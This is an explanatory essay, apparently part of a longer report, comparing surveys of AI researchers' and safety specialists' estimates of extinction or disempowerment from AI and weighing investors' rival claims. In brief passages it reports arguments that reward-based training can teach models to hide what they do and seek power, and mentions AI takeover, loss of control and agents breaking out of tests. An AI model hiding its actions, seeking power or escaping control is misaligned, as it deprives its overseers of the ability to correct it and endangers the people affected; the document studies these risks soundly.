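Their answers to other questions show how much such estimates can depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, one group was asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and on average they said in 17 years. Another group gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. When the question was about every *occupation* instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was still 56 years in 2024. The two dates ought to be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

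The estimates of extinction vary less with the wording, from 5% to 10%. This consistency could mean that respondents agree on the evidence, or that many of them say 5% when they think something is unlikely but possible. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This is some evidence that worried people didn't skew the survey, but it also makes the median look less like the result of expert study.

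Some critics suspect that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them for the chance of extinction in the form "one in so many". This group's answers were nearly a million times lower than those others had given in percentages. A similar drop would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million.

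Grace replies that someone rounding a tiny number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10%, 25% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to express one in a million, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. These are good reasons to doubt that the whole result is a mistake, but they don't show that researchers would still answer 5% after seeing the lightning example. AI Impacts could test this by including the example in the question for a random group in its next survey.

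Grace also argues that even rough guesses disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that governments have to decide what to do about AI, so they will rely on someone's guess whether or not they admit it. Investors are guessing too. Khosla had no better method for his asteroid comparison than the researchers had for their 5%. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

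### What to make of the disagreement

Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that these researchers' answers range from almost zero to certainty, so "the field can't agree on anything". Even the middle half of the answers range from 1% to 25%.

Averaging can sometimes produce an accurate estimate from a group that disagrees. If 100 people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the errors mostly cancel out. Grace similarly says that individual researchers must often be far off, but that this doesn't show that the group is. AI researchers, however, may share the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and none of them has seen a comparable event, so the middle answer could be far too low or far too high.

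One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, since both are intolerable. That argument is convincing for precautions that require giving up little, such as letting outside evaluators into AI companies, but less so for those that require giving up a lot. In the earlier example of a race with China, racing raised the chance of an existential catastrophe by two percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 1% can't believe racing adds that much, and may reasonably choose to race when someone who puts it at 25% would not.

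Some low estimates may assume that governments will step in. A researcher might say 2% because she expects strict regulation, and it would be a mistake to quote her answer as a reason not to regulate. AI Impacts asks for the probability of the outcome without specifying what governments will do, so its results don't show how many respondents assumed they would intervene.

Hanania is right that the surveys can't supply a number to use in a calculation. But about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance that everyone will die or be permanently subjugated at 1% or more, which is not a small risk for an outcome that bad.

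### Which of the investors' claims the surveys contradict

The survey results conflict most clearly with Khosla's 2023 claim that killer AI is about as likely as a fatal asteroid. If such an asteroid struck once every ten million years, the chance in any century would be one in 100,000. In 2023, the median researcher surveyed put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by AI within a century at 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. The 5% includes futures in which people lose power but survive, though this could hardly account for the whole difference.

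Most researchers also reject the conclusion Andreessen draws from what he calls a category error. If AI can't have goals of its own, people's inability to control it should almost never lead to extinction, but the median estimate of that risk was 10% in 2022 and 2023. Some researchers are closer to his view, since a quarter of respondents in 2024 put the overall risk at 1% or less. The surveys can't show that his reasoning is wrong, and the Hugging Face attack is better evidence on that. But they are evidence against his description of the concern as a panic, because the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, seven years before the "hysterical freakout" he described.

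Khosla's ranking of the dangers fits the survey evidence better than his asteroid comparison does. In 2024, AI Impacts also asked researchers which developments over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some 83% chose the spread of false information, and 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% chose dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and a similar share chose authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Only 46% chose a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Like Khosla, more of these researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about what it might do by itself. AI Impacts did not ask them whether China is the greater danger.

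The survey undercuts part of Burry's complaint that warnings about AI are self-serving. Most of the researchers surveyed are not selling shares in an AI company, and the companies he accuses are probably underrepresented among them, so a sales pitch can't be the main source of their concern. The survey doesn't show whether Amodei and Altman had commercial reasons for raising the alarm in September 2026, or whether an investor could use the estimates.

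Thiel's argument is about how to respond to AI's dangers, and researchers are divided on that. In the survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents were split almost evenly on the pace of AI over the next five years. A faster pace would make 34% most optimistic, a slower pace 34%, and the current pace 29%. Since 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, at least one respondent in six apparently saw a risk that large but did not prefer a slower pace.

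## What AI researchers say worries them most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. AI Impacts instead describes a disaster to researchers and asks how likely it is. In its December 2024 survey, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Both figures are correct, so investors who think the danger is overstated could cite the first and their critics the second.

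### How the survey worked

The UCL team started with 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This group was broader than the one AI Impacts surveys because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. The people who replied worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 8% in China, and about 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

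The team did not pay participants, and 5,318 people finished the survey in the month it was open. The team analysed answers from the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent form, who made up 4.3% of the people invited. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts considers the UCL method worse than her own in most respects, partly because the team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure bias from non-response. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are probably not typical of the field. This bias could have raised or lowered the 3.4%, since a researcher who fears extinction might be eager to say so or might ignore yet another survey about AI and society. Chance alone could shift the figure by little more than half a percentage point, so non-response is a much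 bigger source of doubt.

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team refined them into a list of 51. An answer that mentioned several things could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, describes reading thousands of these answers and accepts that the sorting involved subjective judgement.

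### What the researchers wrote

The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked 16th, behind bias, privacy and the public's poor understanding of AI.

The UCL team uses "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, so its "malicious use" category is closer to what safety researchers mean by misuse. The two categories overlap in practice. The team's example of a misuse answer, that AI is a powerful tool "which can be misused in the wrong hands", could easily have gone under malicious use. Karanam notes that few people said what kind of misuse they had in mind. Someone afraid of an engineered plague might therefore have been put in the same category as someone afraid of fake product reviews.

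Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. These researchers were mostly worried about what happens after AI reaches its users. Fewer wrote about problems with the technology itself, such as how hard it is to explain what a model is doing (3.8%).

The team also asked the AI researchers to tick harms on a list. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% more cybercrime and 47% less social contact. The British public had chosen the same top three in an official survey in 2023. The match surprised the team, which had expected researchers' views to be quite different from the public's.

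### What the 3% leaves out

Four other categories contain worries close to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding them to the 3.4% gives 12%.

The true figure is probably lower, because an answer about a superintelligent system escaping control could count in three of these categories. The shares in the whole table add up to about 137%, so many answers went into more than one category. If the five categories overlapped completely, they would cover only 4% of the answers. Some of the answers also had little to do with extinction. The team's example for alignment and control is about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. That could describe a bank using a bad program to approve loans.

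Probably between 4% and 12% of the researchers were most worried about existential risk or something close to it. At 12%, the group would be about as large as the one that named malicious use, and existential risk would look like one of the main worries rather than a fringe one, though 88% would still have named something else.

Just over half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, while 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Khosla holds a similar combination of views. According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk.

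### How the same people can give both answers

A group of researchers can give a risk a median probability of 10% even if only 3% of them name it as their top worry. Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions as follows.

| Number of researchers | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5% or less | Misinformation, job losses and other everyday harms |
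| 48 | 10% | Misinformation, job losses and other everyday harms |
| 3 | 50% | Existential catastrophe |

The researchers' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe is 10%, but only three of them name it as their main worry. A newspaper could report that the typical researcher sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or that 97% are more worried about something else.

One of the 48 might write about fake videos because she is sure they will mislead voters at the next election. That is consistent with her giving a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, as long as "worries you most" doesn't mean "does the most harm on average". A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, and it is hard to see how fake videos could do as much harm. Perhaps she worries most about things she can picture and do something about. Or perhaps she doesn't quite believe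 her own 10%, which would support the critics who think people give such figures without much thought.

AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own survey, where false information worried far more people than a powerful AI with badly chosen goals did. Grace also says that AI researchers, in her experience, commonly express more concern about other problems than about extinction. The two surveys' results therefore seem to differ mainly because of the questions, though UCL's wider range of researchers may also have contributed.

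### The investors' worries on the same list

The UCL answers also show how many researchers share the worries that investors rank above AI catastrophe.

| What the investors fear | Nearest UCL category | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state winning the AI race (Khosla) | Geopolitics | 0.2% |
| An end to technological progress (Thiel) | Slowing progress | 1.0% |
| Harmful regulation (Andreessen, Khosla and Thiel) | Regulation of any kind | 4.0% |
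| Exaggerated claims about AI (Burry) | Hype | 5.1% |

Only about seven of 3,718 people were most worried about geopolitics. The example given of such an answer is a fear that AI will lead to a new cold war. Khosla's concern is different because he fears losing the AI race rather than the race itself.

The 0.2% figure understates support for Khosla's view. He worries about bots manipulating voters, which the UCL team would probably have classed as misinformation or manipulation. Most respondents also worked outside the United States, and a researcher in Shanghai is unlikely to name Chinese leadership in AI as the greatest danger. But even if every researcher who named geopolitics had been thinking of China, they would still have been far outnumbered by those who named existential risk.

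Thiel's fear of a world government has no category of its own. The closest is concentration of power (3.9%), and its example is a few companies controlling AI. The 4.0% for regulation is also hard to interpret, because it includes people who want more regulation, people who want less, and people who expect politicians to regulate badly.

The list best supports the investors on hype, which more people named than existential risk. Among those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Burry would probably agree with many of the people who named it. But complaints about hype can be about promises to cure every disease as well as warnings of doom, so they don't all support the claim that the danger is exaggerated.

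An investor who uses the 3.4% to dismiss existential risk should also dismiss the danger from China, which got a much smaller share. Khosla could reasonably reply that researchers know about algorithms, not foreign policy, and that a danger can be serious even if few of them think of it first. But people worried about existential risk could make the same argument just as reasonably.

Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, which Andrew Ng would welcome, but most also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. They strongly favoured government spending on AI for healthcare and education and were much less keen on military uses, whereas Khosla thinks the race with China deserves a wartime mobilisation.

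### Optimism about AI and support for regulation

Researchers largely share the investors' optimism. In the UCL survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 33% thought the two were about equal, according to Tech Brew. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in 2023.

American experts gave similar answers to the Pew Research Center, an independent polling organisation. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, including conferences on business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% were very or extremely concerned about AI eliminating jobs,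 compared with 56% of the public, so the experts were closer to Andreessen on this question than to most Americans.

The experts' optimism partly reflects who works in the field. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 36% of women. Men made up 81% of the UCL respondents, so a field with more women might be less optimistic.

Although the experts surveyed by McClain and colleagues were optimistic about AI, 56% were more concerned that the government would regulate it too little than too much. The survey also found that 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Andreessen also distrusts regulators, but he concludes that they should leave AI alone.

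None of the concerns that McClain and colleagues report from Pew's survey is about extinction or loss of control. The most common was inaccurate information, which worried 70% of experts. Many of the UCL respondents, who could write whatever they liked, also named misinformation, which suggests that Pew's list didn't create the concern.

Many scientists expect AI to do a great deal of both good and harm. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed 2,352 scientists at American institutions in the spring of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. About 8% of those contacted took part. They rated how likely AI was to have various effects on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 both for strengthening the American economy and for giving some people too much power.

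Bao then used a statistical method to group scientists who gave similar answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, expected both large benefits and large risks. Another 23% expected large benefits and smaller risks, and 21% expected the reverse. The rest had weaker views. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a 2025 journal article by Bao and two colleagues puts the largest group at 40.9% but the sceptical group at only 9.5%. The size of the smaller groups therefore depends heavily on how the analysis divides people.

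Bao also asked the scientists how far they agreed with statements about policy, on a scale from 1 to 5. They leaned slightly towards agreeing with an important part of the investors' argument, that regulation might significantly slow important scientific progress (an average of 3.2). But they tended to disagree that advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks (2.3). Even the group most enthusiastic about AI averaged only 2.7 on that statement.

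*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a view among researchers that it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. These researchers were generally optimistic about AI, which fits poorly with Andreessen's picture of a panic by people who don't appreciate what it can do.

### AI as a normal technology

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually while people stayed in control. If AI is normal in this sense, the main dangers come from how people use it, and governments can deal with them in familiar ways.

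Andreessen also calls AI a tool, but his position and the view that AI is a normal technology lead to different policies. Cars and medicines are normal technologies, and governments regulate both closely because they can kill people. Someone who holds that view of AI might therefore want a good deal of regulation. Many of the UCL respondents were most worried about what users would do, but two-thirds of respondents thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

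Another survey from the same period partly supports the "normal technology" view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), published a report on the future of AI research with separate chapters on safety and AGI. According to The Decoder, it also surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% living in North America. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. People who doubt that AGI is coming have little reason to make existential risk their main worry.

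Those answers may already be out of date. The AAAI survey was part of a study that ended in spring 2025. The UCL respondents answered in mid-2024, before models had improved in the ways that alarmed Amodei and two years before the Hugging Face attack. A researcher who worried about such an attack today might be counted under security, human oversight, or alignment and control, and the 12% includes only the last of these.

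The UCL answers also support the "normal technology" view less strongly than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest. Just over half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, which fits poorly with that view. But the team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some respondents may have been thinking of something fairly modest or very distant.

People who fear extinction can reply that the danger fewest people mention may still be the most serious. Many homeowners would probably say their biggest worry about their house is damp or heating bills, and few would say fire. Most still buy fire insurance, because they could lose everything in a fire. So their main worry is a poor guide to how much they should spend on preventing each problem.

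Like Thiel's argument about the neglected Antichrist, this reply doesn't show how serious the danger is. Insurers can count how often houses burn down, but the case for worrying about AI has to rest on other evidence of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

The UCL team can't use its survey to show that the disaster is unlikely, because it rejects the idea that researchers are good at predicting the future. Karanam writes that their answers were valuable for showing what they currently see as risks. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on problems that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Counting worries doesn't justify that advice without a reason to think that attention to future risks does harm.

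Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but that the subject is "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*). He is worried about many things that he says are already going to happen, including changes to jobs. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he fears that nobody will discuss this if the only question is whether AI will kill everyone.

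Mollick is probably right that headlines and politicians' time are limited, but some measures help with both kinds of danger. An outside evaluator who checks whether a model can break into computers is testing both what a criminal could do with it and what it might do without instructions. But a programme to retrain workers would do nothing to stop people losing control of AI, and a ban on more powerful models wouldn't help anyone who had already lost a job to an existing one. Politicians with time for only one of these two measures couldn't decide between them by counting how many researchers named each worry.

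## What AI safety specialists say

Few of the researchers in the previous surveys work on preventing an AI disaster, and people who work on this think a disaster is much more likely. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers was 10%.

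### The survey before the 2026 Summit

The 59 respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in the study of existential risk. They had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Safety specialists disagree with each other about as widely as AI researchers do. But none of these 59 gave less than 5%, whereas a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents gave 1% or less.

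The two surveys asked different questions. The AI Impacts question named AI as the cause, while the Summit question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war or an engineered plague. One Summit respondent wrote that most of his probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. But the Summit question only covered the period up to 2100, while the general version of the AI Impacts question has no end date. Because the Summit respondents were AI safety specialists, AI probably accounts for most of their 25%, but the gap between 10% and 25% is only a rough measure of how much more worried they are.

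The 25% figure is also not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count toward the figure a future in which AI was in control but human preferences still had a major influence.

The median specialist gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, where 0 is no correlation and −1 is a perfect inverse one).

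### Where they want more effort

The organisers also asked which risks deserved more of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Support was strongest for work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by building a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, the danger most people associate with the respondents, averaged −0.14, which is slightly in favour of fewer resources. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on this risk, while those who expected AGI later leaned towards less.

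Peter Thiel calls safety researchers the foot soldiers of a future tyrant, but these specialists most want more work on stopping one. Many at the Summit would also have sympathised with Khosla's fear of strong AI in the hands of Putin or Xi. They don't necessarily think a human dictator is the greater danger, because the question was about extra effort, and a problem that already takes up most of a field's time may need less extra effort than a neglected one. Some respondents may also have misread the question. One critic suspected that some people asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and felt obliged to cut something.

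When respondents could choose up to three kinds of work to expand, they favoured advocacy, government policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

### Who was in the room

When the results appeared online, one commenter described the survey as an echo chamber. He wrote that the organisers invite people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, have them read memos by the most central proponents of those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree. He guessed that this set of ideas accounts for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

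The organisers' side replied that a meeting about existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it. Attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention, and many people had probably answered before reading any. This is a fair defence against the charge that the memos swayed the results, but it doesn't address the guest list. Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have little reason to become safety leaders. Researchers concerned about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The guest list may also have left out some of the most alarmed people, since critics named campaigners for a pause among the groups such a meeting might miss.

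The 59 respondents weren't a random sample, so their mean of 34% could differ from the mean for all safety specialists by more than about six percentage points, the margin of error for a random sample.

### What specialists said in 2021

Safety specialists were already worried before ChatGPT. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest and most pessimistic safety organisations, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely it was that the same loss would result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about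 40%.

These figures cover more than existential risk as most people would understand it, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been and still be pleasant. One respondent complained that he had to give an answer that compromised between a great future that could have been greater and the destruction of the world.

Answers varied by employer. On the second question, the median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among people at OpenAI. The author had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the probability of the first danger above 10%, but only 58% of those he could identify did.

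A separate survey of 75 specialists around that time found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe from AI. Its question included misuse, which should have pushed the answers up. But it was multiple choice, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. People from MIRI also made up only 2% of those who named an employer, compared with 19% in the first survey.

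Specialists' median estimates in the same period were 10% and 30%, depending on who was asked and how. The Summit's 25% falls between the two and is poor evidence that specialists have become more or less worried since 2021.

### What insiders said in September 2026

The statements that became public in September came from individuals, so they are evidence of what some well-placed people believe, but not of how many of their colleagues agree.

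Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and was not a safety specialist. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that his colleagues agreed the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This is his own account of conversations at work, and nobody has polled Anthropic's staff to check it.

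Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), backed him the next day. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned.

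Coxon's and Hubinger's estimates concern future AI systems. Coxon told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction. Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and said he feared superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*. This limits the value of their inside knowledge. They may have seen models that outsiders haven't, but their estimates depend on a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

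Paul Christiano explained his forecast in more detail. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and he joined its non-profit board in the same week that Coxon resigned. He warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported by Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His reasoning went roughly like this:

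1. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted this within 18 months, and Christiano's own guess ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*.
2. Progress would then feed on itself. Six months might bring bigger improvements in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
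3. Developers train models by rewarding success, which can teach them to hide what they are doing and to seek power. He thinks recent incidents show that this is no longer just theory.
4. Superintelligence could therefore arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and most people could die.

In lectures that November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will do better than that, so 50% is not his overall forecast.

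Christiano has long been concerned about the dangers of AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, notes that he was one of Amodei's co-authors on the 2016 safety paper. In 2026, he changed his view of how soon the danger might come.

Later in the autumn Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company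 paid her salary.

Palisade warns that the group it interviewed isn't representative. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Palisade had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. The posts by Coxon and Hubinger may also be unrepresentative, since an employee who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to announce it.

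Computer security specialists looked at the same incidents and drew a milder conclusion. They argued for tighter oversight and against panic, according to Hall (2026) in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

### Whether specialists know more

Specialists may give higher estimates because they have studied the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers. He knew most of the safety researchers through the safety fellowship that funded the study.

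Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They then said how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Many respondents were barely familiar with AI safety concepts. Instrumental convergence is central to the argument about loss of control, but only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew the least about safety concepts tended to worry the least. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

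A fair number of respondents in this sample shared Andreessen's views. Some 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. But 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought that these risks are overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them.

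Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Even that correlation may be due to a handful of safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs and were far less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated. If they averaged 3.5 out of 4 on familiarity and everyone else averaged about 1.1, the whole sample would show a correlation of around −0.2 even with no link between knowledge and worry within either group.

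The survey also measured whether people knew the jargon, which is different from understanding the argument. Although 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% thought advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about some standard ideas in machine learning. Someone like Andrew Ng could say that safety researchers fear AI because they don't build it, though that would hardly apply to Coxon or Christiano.

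Field ran one direct test of whether learning changes minds. He gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, then asked about the nine statements again. Three texts warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Worry rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, and five minutes' reading can teach only a little, so a longer course might have more effect.

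### Whether worried people become specialists

The less flattering explanation is selection, meaning that researchers who already think the risk is high are more likely to go into safety work. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second go into safety work, the field gains 18 people who say 5% and 20 who say 30%. Without anyone learning anything or changing their mind, the median is 5% among all 1,000 researchers but 30% among the 38 specialists.

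Selection of this sort certainly happens. AI Impacts acknowledges in *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* that every safety researcher it spoke to was already concerned and spent at least some of their working time on reducing the risk. This made them experts but also a one-sided group. Both explanations also fit Marks's remark about senior staff, who may know more about what is coming or may have joined Anthropic early because they were afraid of AI.

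The specialists could still be right despite this selection. A researcher might read the arguments with an open mind, find them convincing and change careers. She would have been worried before she became a specialist, but only because of what she had learned. Climate science also attracts people who think the climate matters, and we don't usually hold that against them, partly because they have made predictions that others could check.

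### What two months of argument left in dispute

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, tested whether a long discussion with people concerned about AI would change sceptics' minds, as it should if the sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. It recruited 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

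Neither group's views moved much closer to the other's. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that access to information couldn't have caused the disagreement, because so much new information and contrary opinion had changed the groups' views so little.

The two groups did agree on a good deal. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. They parted over four later questions:

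- how soon AI would be far better than people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups differed most on timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. Sceptics in this study therefore often expected the trouble to come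 centuries later, which is closer to Andreessen's argument that the world changes slowly than to his argument that AI can't have goals.

This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to read more. But the study had just 22 participants, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Most of the sceptics also weren't AI researchers, and an engineer who has never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade than a superforecaster who has already made up her mind.

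### How to tell knowledge from selection

A lottery would be a good test of whether working on AI safety makes people more worried about AI. A safety fellowship with more strong applicants than places could choose among them at random, then ask all of them to estimate the risk at the start and again a year later. For example, AI researchers in general might say 10%, and all the applicants 20% when they apply. If a year later those who got in say 25% and those who didn't still say 20%, then the fellowship accounts for five points of the 15-point gap between its fellows and AI researchers in general, and the other ten were there before it began. To test people who hadn't chosen the subject, someone could pay randomly chosen AI researchers to study it for a month, with the best sceptical work on the reading list. Researchers could also track down people who have left safety work. If many left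 because they had stopped worrying, surveys of those who stayed would overstate how much the evidence alarms people who study it.

Even a clear rise among the fellows could come from spending a year with worried people. If specialists know more, they should also make better predictions. Researchers could test this by asking specialists and other AI researchers the same questions with deadlines, such as whether agents will break out of a test within a year, and scoring the answers. Specialists might not score higher, since the Hugging Face attack surprised even a specialist like Ajeya Cotra.

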